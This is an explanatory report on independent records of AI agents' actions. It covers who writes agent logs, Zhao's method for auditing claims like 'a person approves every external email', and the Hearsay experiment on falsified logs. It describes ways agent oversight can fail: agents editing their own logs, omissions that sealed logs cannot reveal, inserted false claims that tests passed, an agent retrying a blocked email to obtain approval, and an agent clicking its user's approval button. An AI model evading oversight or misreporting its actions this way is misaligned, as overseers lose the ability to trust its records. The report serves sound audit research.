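# Independent records of what AI agents do on other parties' systems

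## Who writes the record when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. It can open web pages, fill in forms, query databases, send email and run programs. Many of these actions take place on computers that belong to someone else. For example, an agent that books a ferry crossing does so inside the system of a ferry company that had no part in building the agent.

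What anyone can later learn about an agent's actions on another party's system depends on who kept records. The company that built or ran the agent usually has the fullest set, but its conduct may also be in question. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had its own records of an intrusion into its systems, and so did OpenAI and outside investigators.

The *developer* is the company that built the model. The *operator* runs the agent and controls the computers it runs on, and a developer that runs its own agent is both. The *harness* is the software that passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and usually writes the log. The *receiving party* owns the outside system the agent acts on.

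### The path of one web form

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to apply for a street-trading permit through the public form on a town council's website. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the shopkeeper's request, the operator's standing instructions and the text of the council's page. The model returns text that may include some reasoning and ends in a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the arguments are the address of the form and a value for each field. Nothing has reached the council yet, because the model can only output a request.

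The harness reads the tool call and carries it out, typically by controlling a browser or sending a web request. It also logs the session. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a modern harness records the prompts, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering), the replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The call and its result are separate entries that share an identifier, so a reader can match them.

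The request then crosses the network. It may leave through a proxy, which forwards traffic for the operator, and it may reach the council through a content delivery company whose servers sit in front of the site. Either can log the request. Carriers in between can record addresses, times and data volumes, but they cannot read the form if the connection is encrypted.

The council's web server adds a line to its access log. Apache's *Log Files*, the manual page for a widely used web server, lists the usual contents: the network address the request came from, the time, the page and method requested, a status code for success or failure, and the size of the reply. A common longer format adds the referring page, as reported by the client, and the User-Agent, the client software's description of itself. The line does not normally include what the agent typed into the form, which the application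 behind the server stores in the council's database as a new permit request. The harness records the server's reply as the result of the tool call, and the model continues from there.

| Where | What the record holds | Who writes it | Who could change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and text it returned | The developer, or another company that hosts the model | That company |
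| Harness | Instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results | The operator's software | The operator, and in some set-ups the agent |
| Operator's proxy | Destination, time, sometimes content | The operator or its supplier | The same party |
| Delivery company | Address, time, page requested | The delivery company | The delivery company |
| Web server | Address, time, page, status code, User-Agent | The council's software | The council |
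| Council's database | The values in the form | The council's software | The council |

In an ordinary computer, the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, writes the audit trail, and the programs being audited cannot reach it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that an agent's transcript is saved in files that the agent's own tools can modify, so the agent can change its own log.

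Site owners also control their own logs. According to Apache's manual, the owner chooses the format of the access log, can tell the server to skip certain requests, and can remove entries afterwards. The manual presents these as routine maintenance, and they mostly are. An access log grows by a megabyte or more for every 10,000 requests, so owners periodically start new files and often delete old ones. An investigator who arrives late may find that the owner has deleted the logs for the relevant week without meaning to hide anything.

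### Three kinds of record

A *developer's log* is any record written and held by the developer, the operator, or software that either controls. Only this kind of record contains the model's reasoning and its instructions. Without those, nobody can tell whether the agent misread the shopkeeper's request or followed it exactly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. It also calls for the companies that deploy agents to protect those logs against tampering.

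In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the harness was the only writer of its record. An outsider therefore has nothing to compare that record with unless there is a *second writer*, meaning a party or component that keeps its own record of the same actions, outside the control of whoever is under examination. The model provider can sometimes fill that role, because it keeps a copy of each call to the model that the operator cannot alter. This works only when the provider and operator are different companies, because a model developer that runs its own agent holds both copies.

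A *receiver record* is what the receiving party's own system recorded about the agent's requests and their effects. The council can show that a request arrived at a certain minute, that its server accepted it and that a new application appeared in the database. It has no record of why the agent applied or what the shopkeeper had said. If the agent also tried nine other councils, each council has a record of only the requests it received. Some of a receiver record also comes from the client, such as the User-Agent. Apache warns that log files can include text taken directly from the client, which lets a malicious client insert control characters into them.

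*Bystander records* are traces of an agent's activity kept by a third party. A web archive may have saved a page the agent altered. A link scanner, which checks web addresses for malicious content, may have kept an address the agent submitted, with the time. These services did not set out to document agents, and an investigator cannot reconstruct a session from the fragments they hold. But the fragments can establish one point in a disputed sequence of events, and neither side in the dispute wrote them.

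### Five questions to ask of a record

Financial auditors learned long ago to split the question "are the books right?" into parts. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence from the body that oversees audits of public companies in the United States, treats it as one assertion that recorded transactions occurred and as another that the accounts include every transaction they should. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, carries that split over to agents and separates out further matters: whether the record has stayed intact, who was behind an account, and whether anyone with the authority to do so approved the action. That gives five questions for any record of an agent's conduct:

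1. Did the action happen? (occurrence)
2. Is anything missing? (completeness)
3. Has anyone changed the record since? (integrity)
4. Whose agent was it? (attribution)
5. Was the action authorised? (authorisation)

Whether an action occurred is generally the easiest thing to establish. The harness log shows that the model generated a request to submit the form and that the harness recorded a reply. The council's database is stronger evidence, because the stored application is itself the effect of the submission.

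Completeness is much harder to check, since a missing entry leaves nothing to examine. The practical test is to compare two records of the same actions and look for entries that appear in only one. US Federal Rule of Evidence 803, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, allows a party to use the absence of an entry as proof that something did not happen, but only if somebody regularly kept a record of matters of that kind and the other side does not show circumstances that make the record untrustworthy. The requirement for a regular record also makes sense for web servers, because if the council has configured its server not to log some class of request, the absence of such requests from the access log proves very little.

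Integrity is the question that computing has good tools to answer. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A writer who controls the whole chain can recompute it from the edit onwards, so it helps if another party holds a recent hash. A *digital signature* is a value that the signer computes from the data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and whether it has changed since.

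Companies offer logs sealed with signatures and hash chains as audit trails. The seal guards against changes made after the entries are written. Dai and colleagues stress that it does not show the entries were true when the harness wrote them, and Zhao proves formally that a sealed log can also hide an omission.

The receiver's record is often weak evidence of whose agent acted. The address in the access log may belong to a proxy, and the User-Agent is whatever the client reports about itself. The user name field stays empty when a page requires no login. If a person and an agent share an account, even a login may not show which of them acted. The developer could often identify whose agent it was by finding the session that sent the request in its own log, but it may also have the most to lose by disclosing this.

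In the permit example, authorisation means permission from both the shopkeeper and the council. The developer's log contains the evidence of whether the shopkeeper asked for the application. The council's terms of use and access controls are the evidence of whether it allows automated submissions. A status code for success shows only that the server accepted the request, and a badly secured server accepts many requests that its owner never meant to permit.

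### The interested witness

People have long used independent witnesses because they distrust a party's own account. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) traces this practice from Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, on which named third parties impressed their own seals, through Roman notaries to court reporters. Figuera argues that the usual way of logging AI agents goes against this practice because the party whose activity is logged also produces the log.

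Auditors follow rules based on the same distrust. Under the PCAOB's standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Auditors who rely on information the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and asking the staff is not enough by itself. When the company passes on electronic material it received from outsiders, auditors must find out how the company received and handled it, and test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would prevent modification. By the same reasoning, a website's log is weaker evidence when the public sees it only through a developer's own report than when it comes directly from the website.

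American courts also distinguish routine records from accounts prepared with a dispute in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train engineer had given a statement to a railroad official and a representative of a state commission two days after a collision at a railway crossing. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as an ordinary business record. The U.S. Supreme Court excluded it. Courts trust payrolls and bills of lading because a business needs them to run, but the Court wrote of accident reports that "their primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading." If such reports counted as business records, any firm could have its version of its own accidents admitted simply by collecting them regularly.

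The distinction fits agents fairly well. A harness log kept during the session resembles the payroll, and an incident report that a developer publishes after a complaint resembles the engineer's statement. The log deserves more weight, though it still has only one writer.

Dai and colleagues call harness logs "hearsay", but the word is an analogy and probably does not describe the law. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output at all, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a process. The committee was concerned with whether such output is reliable. It was thinking less of logs than of AI output offered as something like expert evidence, such as a program's comparison of two works of art.

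The receiving party is not necessarily a neutral witness either. A company that has suffered a break-in may want to understate the damage to reassure its customers, or overstate it if it plans to sue. Figuera concedes that a receiving service may collude with the operator, or may itself have been under an attacker's control. Its record may also be wrong. The Law Gazette counts more than 900 British subpostmasters who were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, a Post Office computer system that was not working properly. The Post Office was the receiving party, since the subpostmasters entered their transactions into its system. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The UK government opened that presumption to review in *Use of evidence generated by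 software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

The test from *Palmer* therefore applies to the council as much as to the developer. An entry the council's server logged before anyone complained carries more weight than a statement its press office issued a month later.

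## An audit claim worked through: "a person approves every external email"

The five questions above apply to one action at a time. Companies that run agents tend to make broader promises, such as "a person approves every external email". To check such a promise, an outsider needs to know which records would settle it and who writes them. In October 2026 Zhao published a method for working this out and applied it to that sentence. Zhao invented the firm, the emails and the logs for teaching and ran no agent, so the example demonstrates the reasoning but provides no evidence about how real agents behave.

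The method builds on *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which dealt with single actions. In the paper's scenario, an office agent reads customer records and emails someone outside the company, who complains a day later that the message disclosed information it should have left out. An auditor asks whether the email complied with a stated policy. If the log lacks a field that the policy depends on, the auditor cannot decide, however many other events the log contains. For example, an auditor cannot check a rule that requires prior approval against a log with no field for approvals. A claim about *every* email is harder to check, because the auditor must also know that no email is missing from the log.

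### Making the claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* when it specifies four things:

1. the policy, and which version of it;
2. the actions and the period the claim covers;
3. the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

The operator and auditor settle all four before reaching a verdict. Otherwise an operator that found an awkward email could decide that the policy had never covered emails of that sort. Zhao adapts the idea from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, under which practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept a job. Under that test, an auditor would turn down the claim "our agent is safe" before looking at any logs.

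A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action within its scope violated the policy. When the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action within its scope, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

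The firm in the example has an agent that reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails documents out. The firm also has an *authorization server*, which issues permissions called *grants*, and a *mail gateway*. Every external email must pass through the gateway, which computes a hash of each attachment. Policy P-7 requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

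The claim "a person approves every external email" doesn't specify a policy version, period, record or writer. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met P-7, version 3.

That is a narrower claim than the original. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, although an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message. One grant can also list several documents for one recipient, so a person may have approved a batch without looking at the individual emails. And an email can meet P-7 despite a history an auditor would want to know about, because P-7 doesn't cover earlier blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's first attempt at an email, and the agent then changed the content, tried again and obtained a person's approval.

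### Three logs of the same emails

The agent writes its own log, which the operator supplies to the auditor. This log has signatures and a hash chain, but nobody outside the firm holds a *checkpoint*, a copy of a recent hash to compare it with. The authorization server writes the grant log, which the firm's identity team exports. The gateway writes the delivery log, which the IT department exports.

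Zhao tests the claim against five states of the evidence, labelled A to E. In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which shows an approval step but no limit on the domains the agent may email. The missing limit is a reason to worry, since the agent's task involves a single outside lawyer. But the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true. In each of the other four states, the result depends on one email.

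| State and email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: tx-19, 4 March | Sent under grant g-5531 | User "alvarez" approved g-5531 at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered at 10:02:15, same recipient and hash | Met P-7 |
| C: tx-23, 6 March | Sent to press@example.net; a confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete for the period; no grant covers this email | Delivered to an external address, same hash | Violated P-7 |
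| D: tx-31 | Sent; no grant, and no identifier to match it with other logs | The firm lost this hour's log in a storage migration | The case does not specify an entry | Undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | No entry; the sealed log lists three emails | No matching grant | Delivered; the gateway lists four emails from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Three separate systems recorded tx-19, and their records agree. This is the strongest evidence in the example, but it covers only one email. To support the claim for March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery the same way.

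For tx-23, the agent's log contains a confirmation under alvarez's account. The agent's chat interface wrote that entry, and under P-7 only grants from the authorization server count as approval. AIMS, a draft internet standard for agent identity, likewise does not treat such a confirmation as authorization. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The logs show only that the approval the firm's policy requires did not exist. Alvarez may well have wanted the email sent and clicked to say so.

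The auditor cannot find a grant for tx-31 either, but reporting a violation here would be a mistake, because someone may have approved the email and the migration may have destroyed the proof. Zhao advises auditors to report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. This may be too lenient. If the firm had instead lost the log for the hour of tx-23, the verdict on the claim would have changed from contradicted to undecidable, which a firm with something to hide would prefer. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened, and leaves the question for discussion.

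State E matters most to anyone a company has offered a "tamper-proof" log. The agent's log passes every signature and hash-chain check, but it lists three emails where the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log does not cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. Or a person may have used the same account, in which case the email falls outside the claim. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could probably tell.

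The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020), the British edition of an international auditing standard, separates occurrence from completeness, as the PCAOB does, and occurrence also requires that the transactions belong to the entity. The accountancy body ACCA explains to its students that the two are tested in opposite directions. An auditor tests occurrence by tracing selected ledger entries back to invoices and dispatch notes, and completeness by starting from the orders and checking that each one reached the ledger. In Zhao's example, an auditor who started from the agent's log and looked up each email at the gateway would find nothing wrong in State E, and would find the fourth email only by starting from the gateway. The auditor would then still need to establish whether that email was the agent's, which corresponds to the standard's requirement that transactions belong to the entity.

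### Why the agent's log can never support the claim by itself

Zhao proves, under a simple model, that this difficulty is general. The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may leave actions out, but it never records one that did not happen. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including all its records. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

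Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and its log lists both. In a second case, it also sends a third email, *c*, which has no grant, and the log leaves out *c*. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, but the log is the same in both, so an auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

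Let *V* be the rule that turns records into a verdict, and let *R(w)* be the records it reads in world *w*. If *R(w₁)* = *R(w₂)*, then *V* must return the same verdict in both worlds. If the claim also holds in *w₁* but fails in *w₂*, a sound *V* cannot return "supported" or "contradicted" in either world. The impossibility results follow from this lemma.

The result about coverage follows directly from the lemma. If, whatever happened in March, one more violating email could have gone out without changing any independent record the auditor reads, then no sound rule can return "supported". That answer is wrong if the claim is already false. If the claim is true, one extra violating email that the audited party leaves out of its log would make it false while the auditor's records stayed the same, so the lemma applies.

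Anyone who reads only the agent's log is in this position, however long and orderly the log is. An auditor who has the gateway's log is in the same position if the agent can send mail another way, for instance by opening a webmail account in a browser. The gateway helps only because the firm routes every external email through it, so the auditor also needs evidence of that routing. Zhao accepts that an audit of logs cannot rule out that something bypassed every recorded path.

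Seals do not change the result. They can expose later edits, especially if an outside party holds a checkpoint, but they do not reveal that the agent never wrote an entry for *c*. The log's signatures are valid, its chain is intact and the checkpoint matches. The log in State E is at the top of Nian and colleagues' scale for log integrity, which runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed.

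Numbering the entries exposes omissions only if someone other than the audited party assigns the numbers. Otherwise, the audited party can label *a* and *b* as 1 and 2 and never give *c* a number. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture in which separate witness programs record every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegation, and number the entries on each channel. An omitted entry then leaves a visible gap, unless the action took place on a channel with no witness.

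Approvals have the same problem. If the agent's log is the only record that a person approved an email's recipient and attachment, the records could be identical even if nobody had approved them. The independent record also has to include the details the policy mentions. A server entry showing that alvarez approved "an email" would not be enough for P-7, because the agent could have changed the recipient afterwards.

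### Why one exception can refute it

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. Zhao's argument, applied to tx-23, has four steps:

1. The gateway shows the delivery and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent the email. Under the model, neither records things that did not happen, so the agent did send it.
2. P-7 requires a grant for that email.
3. The grant log is complete for the period in which anyone could have approved the email, and the audited party cannot alter it. If there had been a grant, the log would contain it.
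4. The log contains none. The claim is therefore false in every world that fits these records, whatever else the agent's log may have left out.

The claim is easier to contradict than to support, partly because one counterexample disproves "every". The auditor also needs coverage of the whole month to support the claim, but only a grant log for the time around one email to contradict it. That log must be complete for that time, as State D shows. Similarly, under the American evidence rule, a missing entry counts only if somebody regularly kept such records. A flat ban, such as one on all email to a particular competitor, would be easier to test, because one authenticated delivery would contradict a claim of compliance without any complete log.

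An interested party's log is therefore still worth having. Step 1 relies on it because other people may use the agent's account, and the gateway alone might not show who sent the email.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The impossibility results hold even without the model's favourable assumptions. Dropping an assumption adds possible histories and removes none, so the pairs of histories that an auditor could not tell apart are still there. For example, if a log cannot support the claim when everyone else's records are accurate, inaccurate records will not change that. However, the definite verdicts, "supported" and "contradicted", may not hold once an assumption is dropped.

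Independent writers sometimes miss events, and the resulting audit error depends on which log has the gap. If the gateway failed to record some deliveries, an auditor could call the claim supported when it is false. If the authorization server failed to record some grants, properly approved emails would look like violations, and the auditor could call a true claim contradicted.

Both kinds of system lose data. In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs over a period of more than two weeks, and Cybersecurity Dive lists Entra, its identity service, among the products affected. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the cause was a bug in an internal monitoring program that appeared when Microsoft rolled out a fix for another problem. Microsoft told the affected customers, so an auditor could have known to answer "undecidable",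 as in State D. An unannounced gap is more dangerous. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes one in a Microsoft product for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the product did not log four types of administrative action, including some that concerned how agents were shared and their logging settings. Microsoft corrected this by 5 October after Datadog reported it, but in March 2026 two of the four types were again not being logged consistently. Anyone relying on that log could have mistaken a missing entry for evidence that nobody had changed an agent.

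A record can also be accurate and authentic but cover less than a reader supposes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) discusses a company that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of those, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's tool. A hash of such a reading is correct, and anyone could sign it, but it is evidence only about the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to come with a statement of whether the observation finished, what population it was drawn from, and what the writer excluded and why.

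Zhao's verdicts depend heavily on the condition "if complete", and the worked case assumes that the server's log was complete at the relevant time. Comparing the logs in both directions gives some protection, because an email that appears in the agent's log but not in the gateway's would reveal a fault in the gateway, but the comparison would not detect an email missing from both logs.

**The writers are not independent of the firm.** The gateway and the authorization server belong to other teams in the same company. That is adequate for a manager checking on the team that runs the agent. But the firm made the claim, and all three logs belong to it. For a customer or regulator who doubts the firm, none of the three counts as a second writer, and the coverage result applies to all of them together. The recipients' mail servers would count, although each would have only the emails addressed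 to it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting records, categorising events favourably or falsifying them. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. Buyers should probably also ask who employs the writer.

**The audited party invents entries.** It isn't safe to assume that this never happens. Dai and colleagues made a harness insert sentences the model had never produced, and the harness's hash chain still verified. In the email case, invented entries would most weaken step 1 of the argument about tx-23. Suppose an employee leaked the document through the shared account, and the team then wrote a log entry blaming the agent. The gateway would confirm that the email went out, the grant log would contain no approval, and the auditor would wrongly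 conclude that the agent had broken P-7. Having the gateway identify the sending program would help here too.

**Someone else uses the approver's account.** Under the model, an approval from a signed-in account counts as the account holder's own. An agent that operates its user's browser could, in principle, click the approval button itself, and the authorization server would record alvarez as the approver. P-7 excludes grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf, but only if the server can distinguish them from grants the user approved.

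### Objections, and a test nobody has run

Zhao rejects the objection that a signed, tamper-evident log is sufficient, because the result about omissions shows that no seal can reveal an event the log never recorded. Zhao also rejects the objection that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act already settles the matter by requiring logs, because the article does not say which records, by which writers, would settle a particular claim.

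The remaining objection is that a person should approve every action separately, as the firm's original sentence seems to promise. Zhao thinks this may encourage people to click through requests without reading them, and prefers one approval for a clearly defined batch, since an auditor can still check it against each email. That is reasonable for auditing, but people may not read a list of twenty attachments more carefully than twenty separate requests, and Zhao has no data on this. An auditor also could not tell from either kind of log what the approver understood.

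The method also cannot check policies that depend on meaning. An auditor can compare a recipient's address with a grant, but someone has to read the emails to judge whether they disclose "no identifying information". Zhao does not cover chains of agents that delegate work to one another. Having a second party log everyone's correspondence also creates a privacy problem, and Zhao's only advice on it is that the party keep just the fields the decision rule needs.

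Zhao also states, "We did not test the method," but the chapter outlines a test. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields, whole entries or the independent log, and re-sign a shortened agent log so that its seal verified. They would time each check and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they correctly answered "undecidable" and how often they wrongly reported a contradiction. Such a test would measure how well auditors apply the rules to planted faults. How reliable a verdict is in practice would also depend on how often real gateways and authorization servers have unnoticed gaps, which researchers would have to measure separately.

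## An experiment on whether an outsider can check an agent's log

*Hearsay*, a study by Dai and colleagues, tests whether someone who was not present at an agent's session can check its log without trusting the software that wrote it. They ran coding agents through several hundred sessions, falsified some of the logs and measured who could detect the changes. The study came out in September 2026, and they added more sessions in November. It uses logs from real sessions and concerns one session at a time, whereas Zhao used invented emails and logs to make a claim about a month of emails.

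### Sixteen frameworks, each with one writer

The researchers first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, which are harness software that others can install or build on. They included OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Anthropic's Claude Code, because its source code is not public. To pass, a framework had to keep a log that an outsider could compare with something the framework had not written. None passed. Three keep a log that they only add to, and one of these also has a checksum, but the framework computes it itself. The other thirteen have neither feature.

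Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, made these judgements after reading each framework's code three times, and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, repeated the work, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found that no framework passed. Two people re-judged 33 verdicts on properties other than logs and agreed with 26. This was one short of the 80% agreement the researchers had required in advance, so they dropped their claims about those properties. People separately re-judged the one log verdict on which the two models disagreed, and agreed with Claude.

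The finding is probably still right, because the code is public and a single counterexample would refute it. Nian and colleagues also found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. But four of the sixteen projects were close to dormant, and an audit of source code would miss any logging that a company runs around these frameworks.

### False logs with valid seals, and honest logs with gaps

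To test whether a hash chain exposes false logging, the researchers added one to the log of aider, a coding tool, and then made aider log falsely as it ran. In 14 sessions, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain was valid for all 28 logs.

Zhao's proof predicts this for omissions, and some designers of sealed logs concede the limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log anchored to a blockchain, explicitly lists completeness as something the system does not aim for. The system protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that every event will.

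The gaps in SWE-agent's logs are more troubling because they were not deliberate. SWE-agent is a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per reply. If a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 sessions with GPT-5.5 on an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing. The model had sent 21 of these together with other calls, 14 included an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and the researchers could not explain the remaining two.

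SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so those gaps hide attempts rather than completed actions. Attempts can still matter, as in the case Nian and colleagues describe, where a policy check blocked an agent's first version of an email. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered logs and counted 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. That count is probably a little low, because their automatic check found only 15 of the 19 incomplete logs from the GPT-5.5 sessions.

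Such gaps also affect people who use logs to evaluate agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read logs as well as scores, because a score doesn't show whether an agent solved a problem or looked up the answer. One of their principles is that the harness must not leave out significant parts of a session. Nobody could have tested SWE-agent's logs against that principle by reading them, because each log looks complete. Dai and colleagues found the missing calls only because they had kept a separate record.

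### How the researchers tested readers

The main experiment used five harnesses. Aider, cline and opencode are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent come from research. Each of the fourteen tasks involved a fault in a codebase. Eight recreated failures from production systems with synthetic data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a seven-minute limit. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 in 140 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and GPT-5.5 in 84, which covered only three of the harnesses.

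Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro served as readers. A model received the log of one session and two items that the researchers had produced themselves: the output of the failing test before the session and a list of the code changes at the end. It had to say what steps the agent took, what the fault was and whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the log. Human volunteers repeated several of the measurements on samples.

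The models also had to quote the passages behind each answer. A mechanical rule then labelled every quotation by who had written it. The agent's own words count as *narration*. Anything else counts as *corroborated*, including a tool's output as the harness recorded it, and a quotation is *witnessed* if someone outside the harness wrote it. In one log, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent claimed in its next message that all checks had passed. The output counts as corroborated and the agent's claim as narration. This standard for corroboration is lenient, since a dishonest harness could have changed the output too.

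*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) had already tested whether records contain enough evidence to answer questions about an agent's decisions. On its 64 cases, methods that only checked whether a suitable record existed overstated what the record could establish. Those records were synthetic, whereas Dai and colleagues used real files left by harnesses and traced who wrote each passage.

### What readers could and could not tell

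Honest logs helped readers identify the fault. The Claude reader named it in 91% of sessions with the log, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. None of them exceeded 17% with only the final code. Five people each read one log per task, and their majority answer was right in 11 of 14 cases. The models' figures use the majority verdict of three grading models. The strictest grader alone would have given Claude 72% and Gemini 49%.

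The models were much worse at judging the evidence behind their answers. Claude described 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 69% were under the rule. The corresponding figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Before the GPT-5.5 sessions, the researchers predicted that Claude would again overstate its evidence by at least 10 percentage points, and it overstated it by 30. Between 4% and 15% of the models' quotations did not appear in the material.

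Only 16% to 22% of the quotations were witnessed, but that figure is mostly a result of the design, which gave readers only two witnessed items to quote from. The finding of overstatement is more reliable. Five people checked the rule's labels on 100 quotations and agreed with 82 of them. They could not find the passage for another ten, and they were stricter than the rule on seven of the remaining eight.

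To test whether a reader could detect tampering, the researchers copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. The share of altered logs that a reader flags means little unless we also know how often the reader flags unaltered ones. In an extreme case from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which used a simulated customer-support desk, a small model flagged 99% of the faulty sessions and all 100 of the clean ones. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching clean sessions from the flag rate on the faulty ones. The last column below makes the same subtraction using counts.

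| Reader | Altered logs flagged, of 115 | Clean logs flagged, of 115 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 | 6 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 48 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 23 | 33 |
| People, majority of three | 42 | 11 | 31 |

Claude and Gemini are level on Mohammadi's measure, although Gemini does far better in the first column of figures. Claude missed half of the alterations, and Gemini wrongly flagged two in five unaltered logs. Which error is worse depends on what happens after a log is flagged. The alterations were careful, so readers would presumably catch more of them if they were careless.

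Some readers had particular trouble detecting omissions. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the logs with a missing entry, but also 20% of the clean logs. The researchers also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the 28 false aider logs and a set of faithful ones were faithful accounts. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful logs.

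The invented statement about passing tests was easier to spot, because the log contained no output from any such test run. When asked about the log's faithfulness, Claude flagged the statement in all 14 logs. But when asked only what had happened in the session, Claude quoted it as the agent's own report, again in all 14. Auditors who use models to read logs should therefore ask explicitly about tampering. A better model might notice more contradictions of this sort, but material can be omitted from a log without creating one.

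### Adding a second writer

A harness must call the model and act on its surroundings to work, so the researchers recorded both. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. The *sandbox*, the closed environment in which the agent ran, logged every process the session started and every file it changed. In later tests it also logged exit codes, the numbers that programs return to signal success or failure. All of these records went into a *ledger* outside the harness. A hash chain linked the ledger's entries, and a public service timestamped the latest one.

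A program then compared the ledger and the log in both directions, much as auditors test completeness and occurrence. The *omission check* searches the log for each message in the ledger. The *fabrication check* searches the ledger for each passage in the log, so it also catches reworded passages. Each log format needs a short rule for dividing the file into passages, plus exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds, such as an error notice.

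| Logs | Altered logs reported | Clean logs flagged by the fabrication check | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| aider logging falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 | Researchers knew what was false |
| Claude sessions | 98 of 115 | Not measurable | Rules written on these logs, originals at hand |
| DeepSeek sessions | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 | New logs, some exemptions added after reading them |
| GPT-5.5 sessions, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 | All rules fixed before the sessions |
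| GPT-5.5 sessions, cline and opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 | Same fixed rules |

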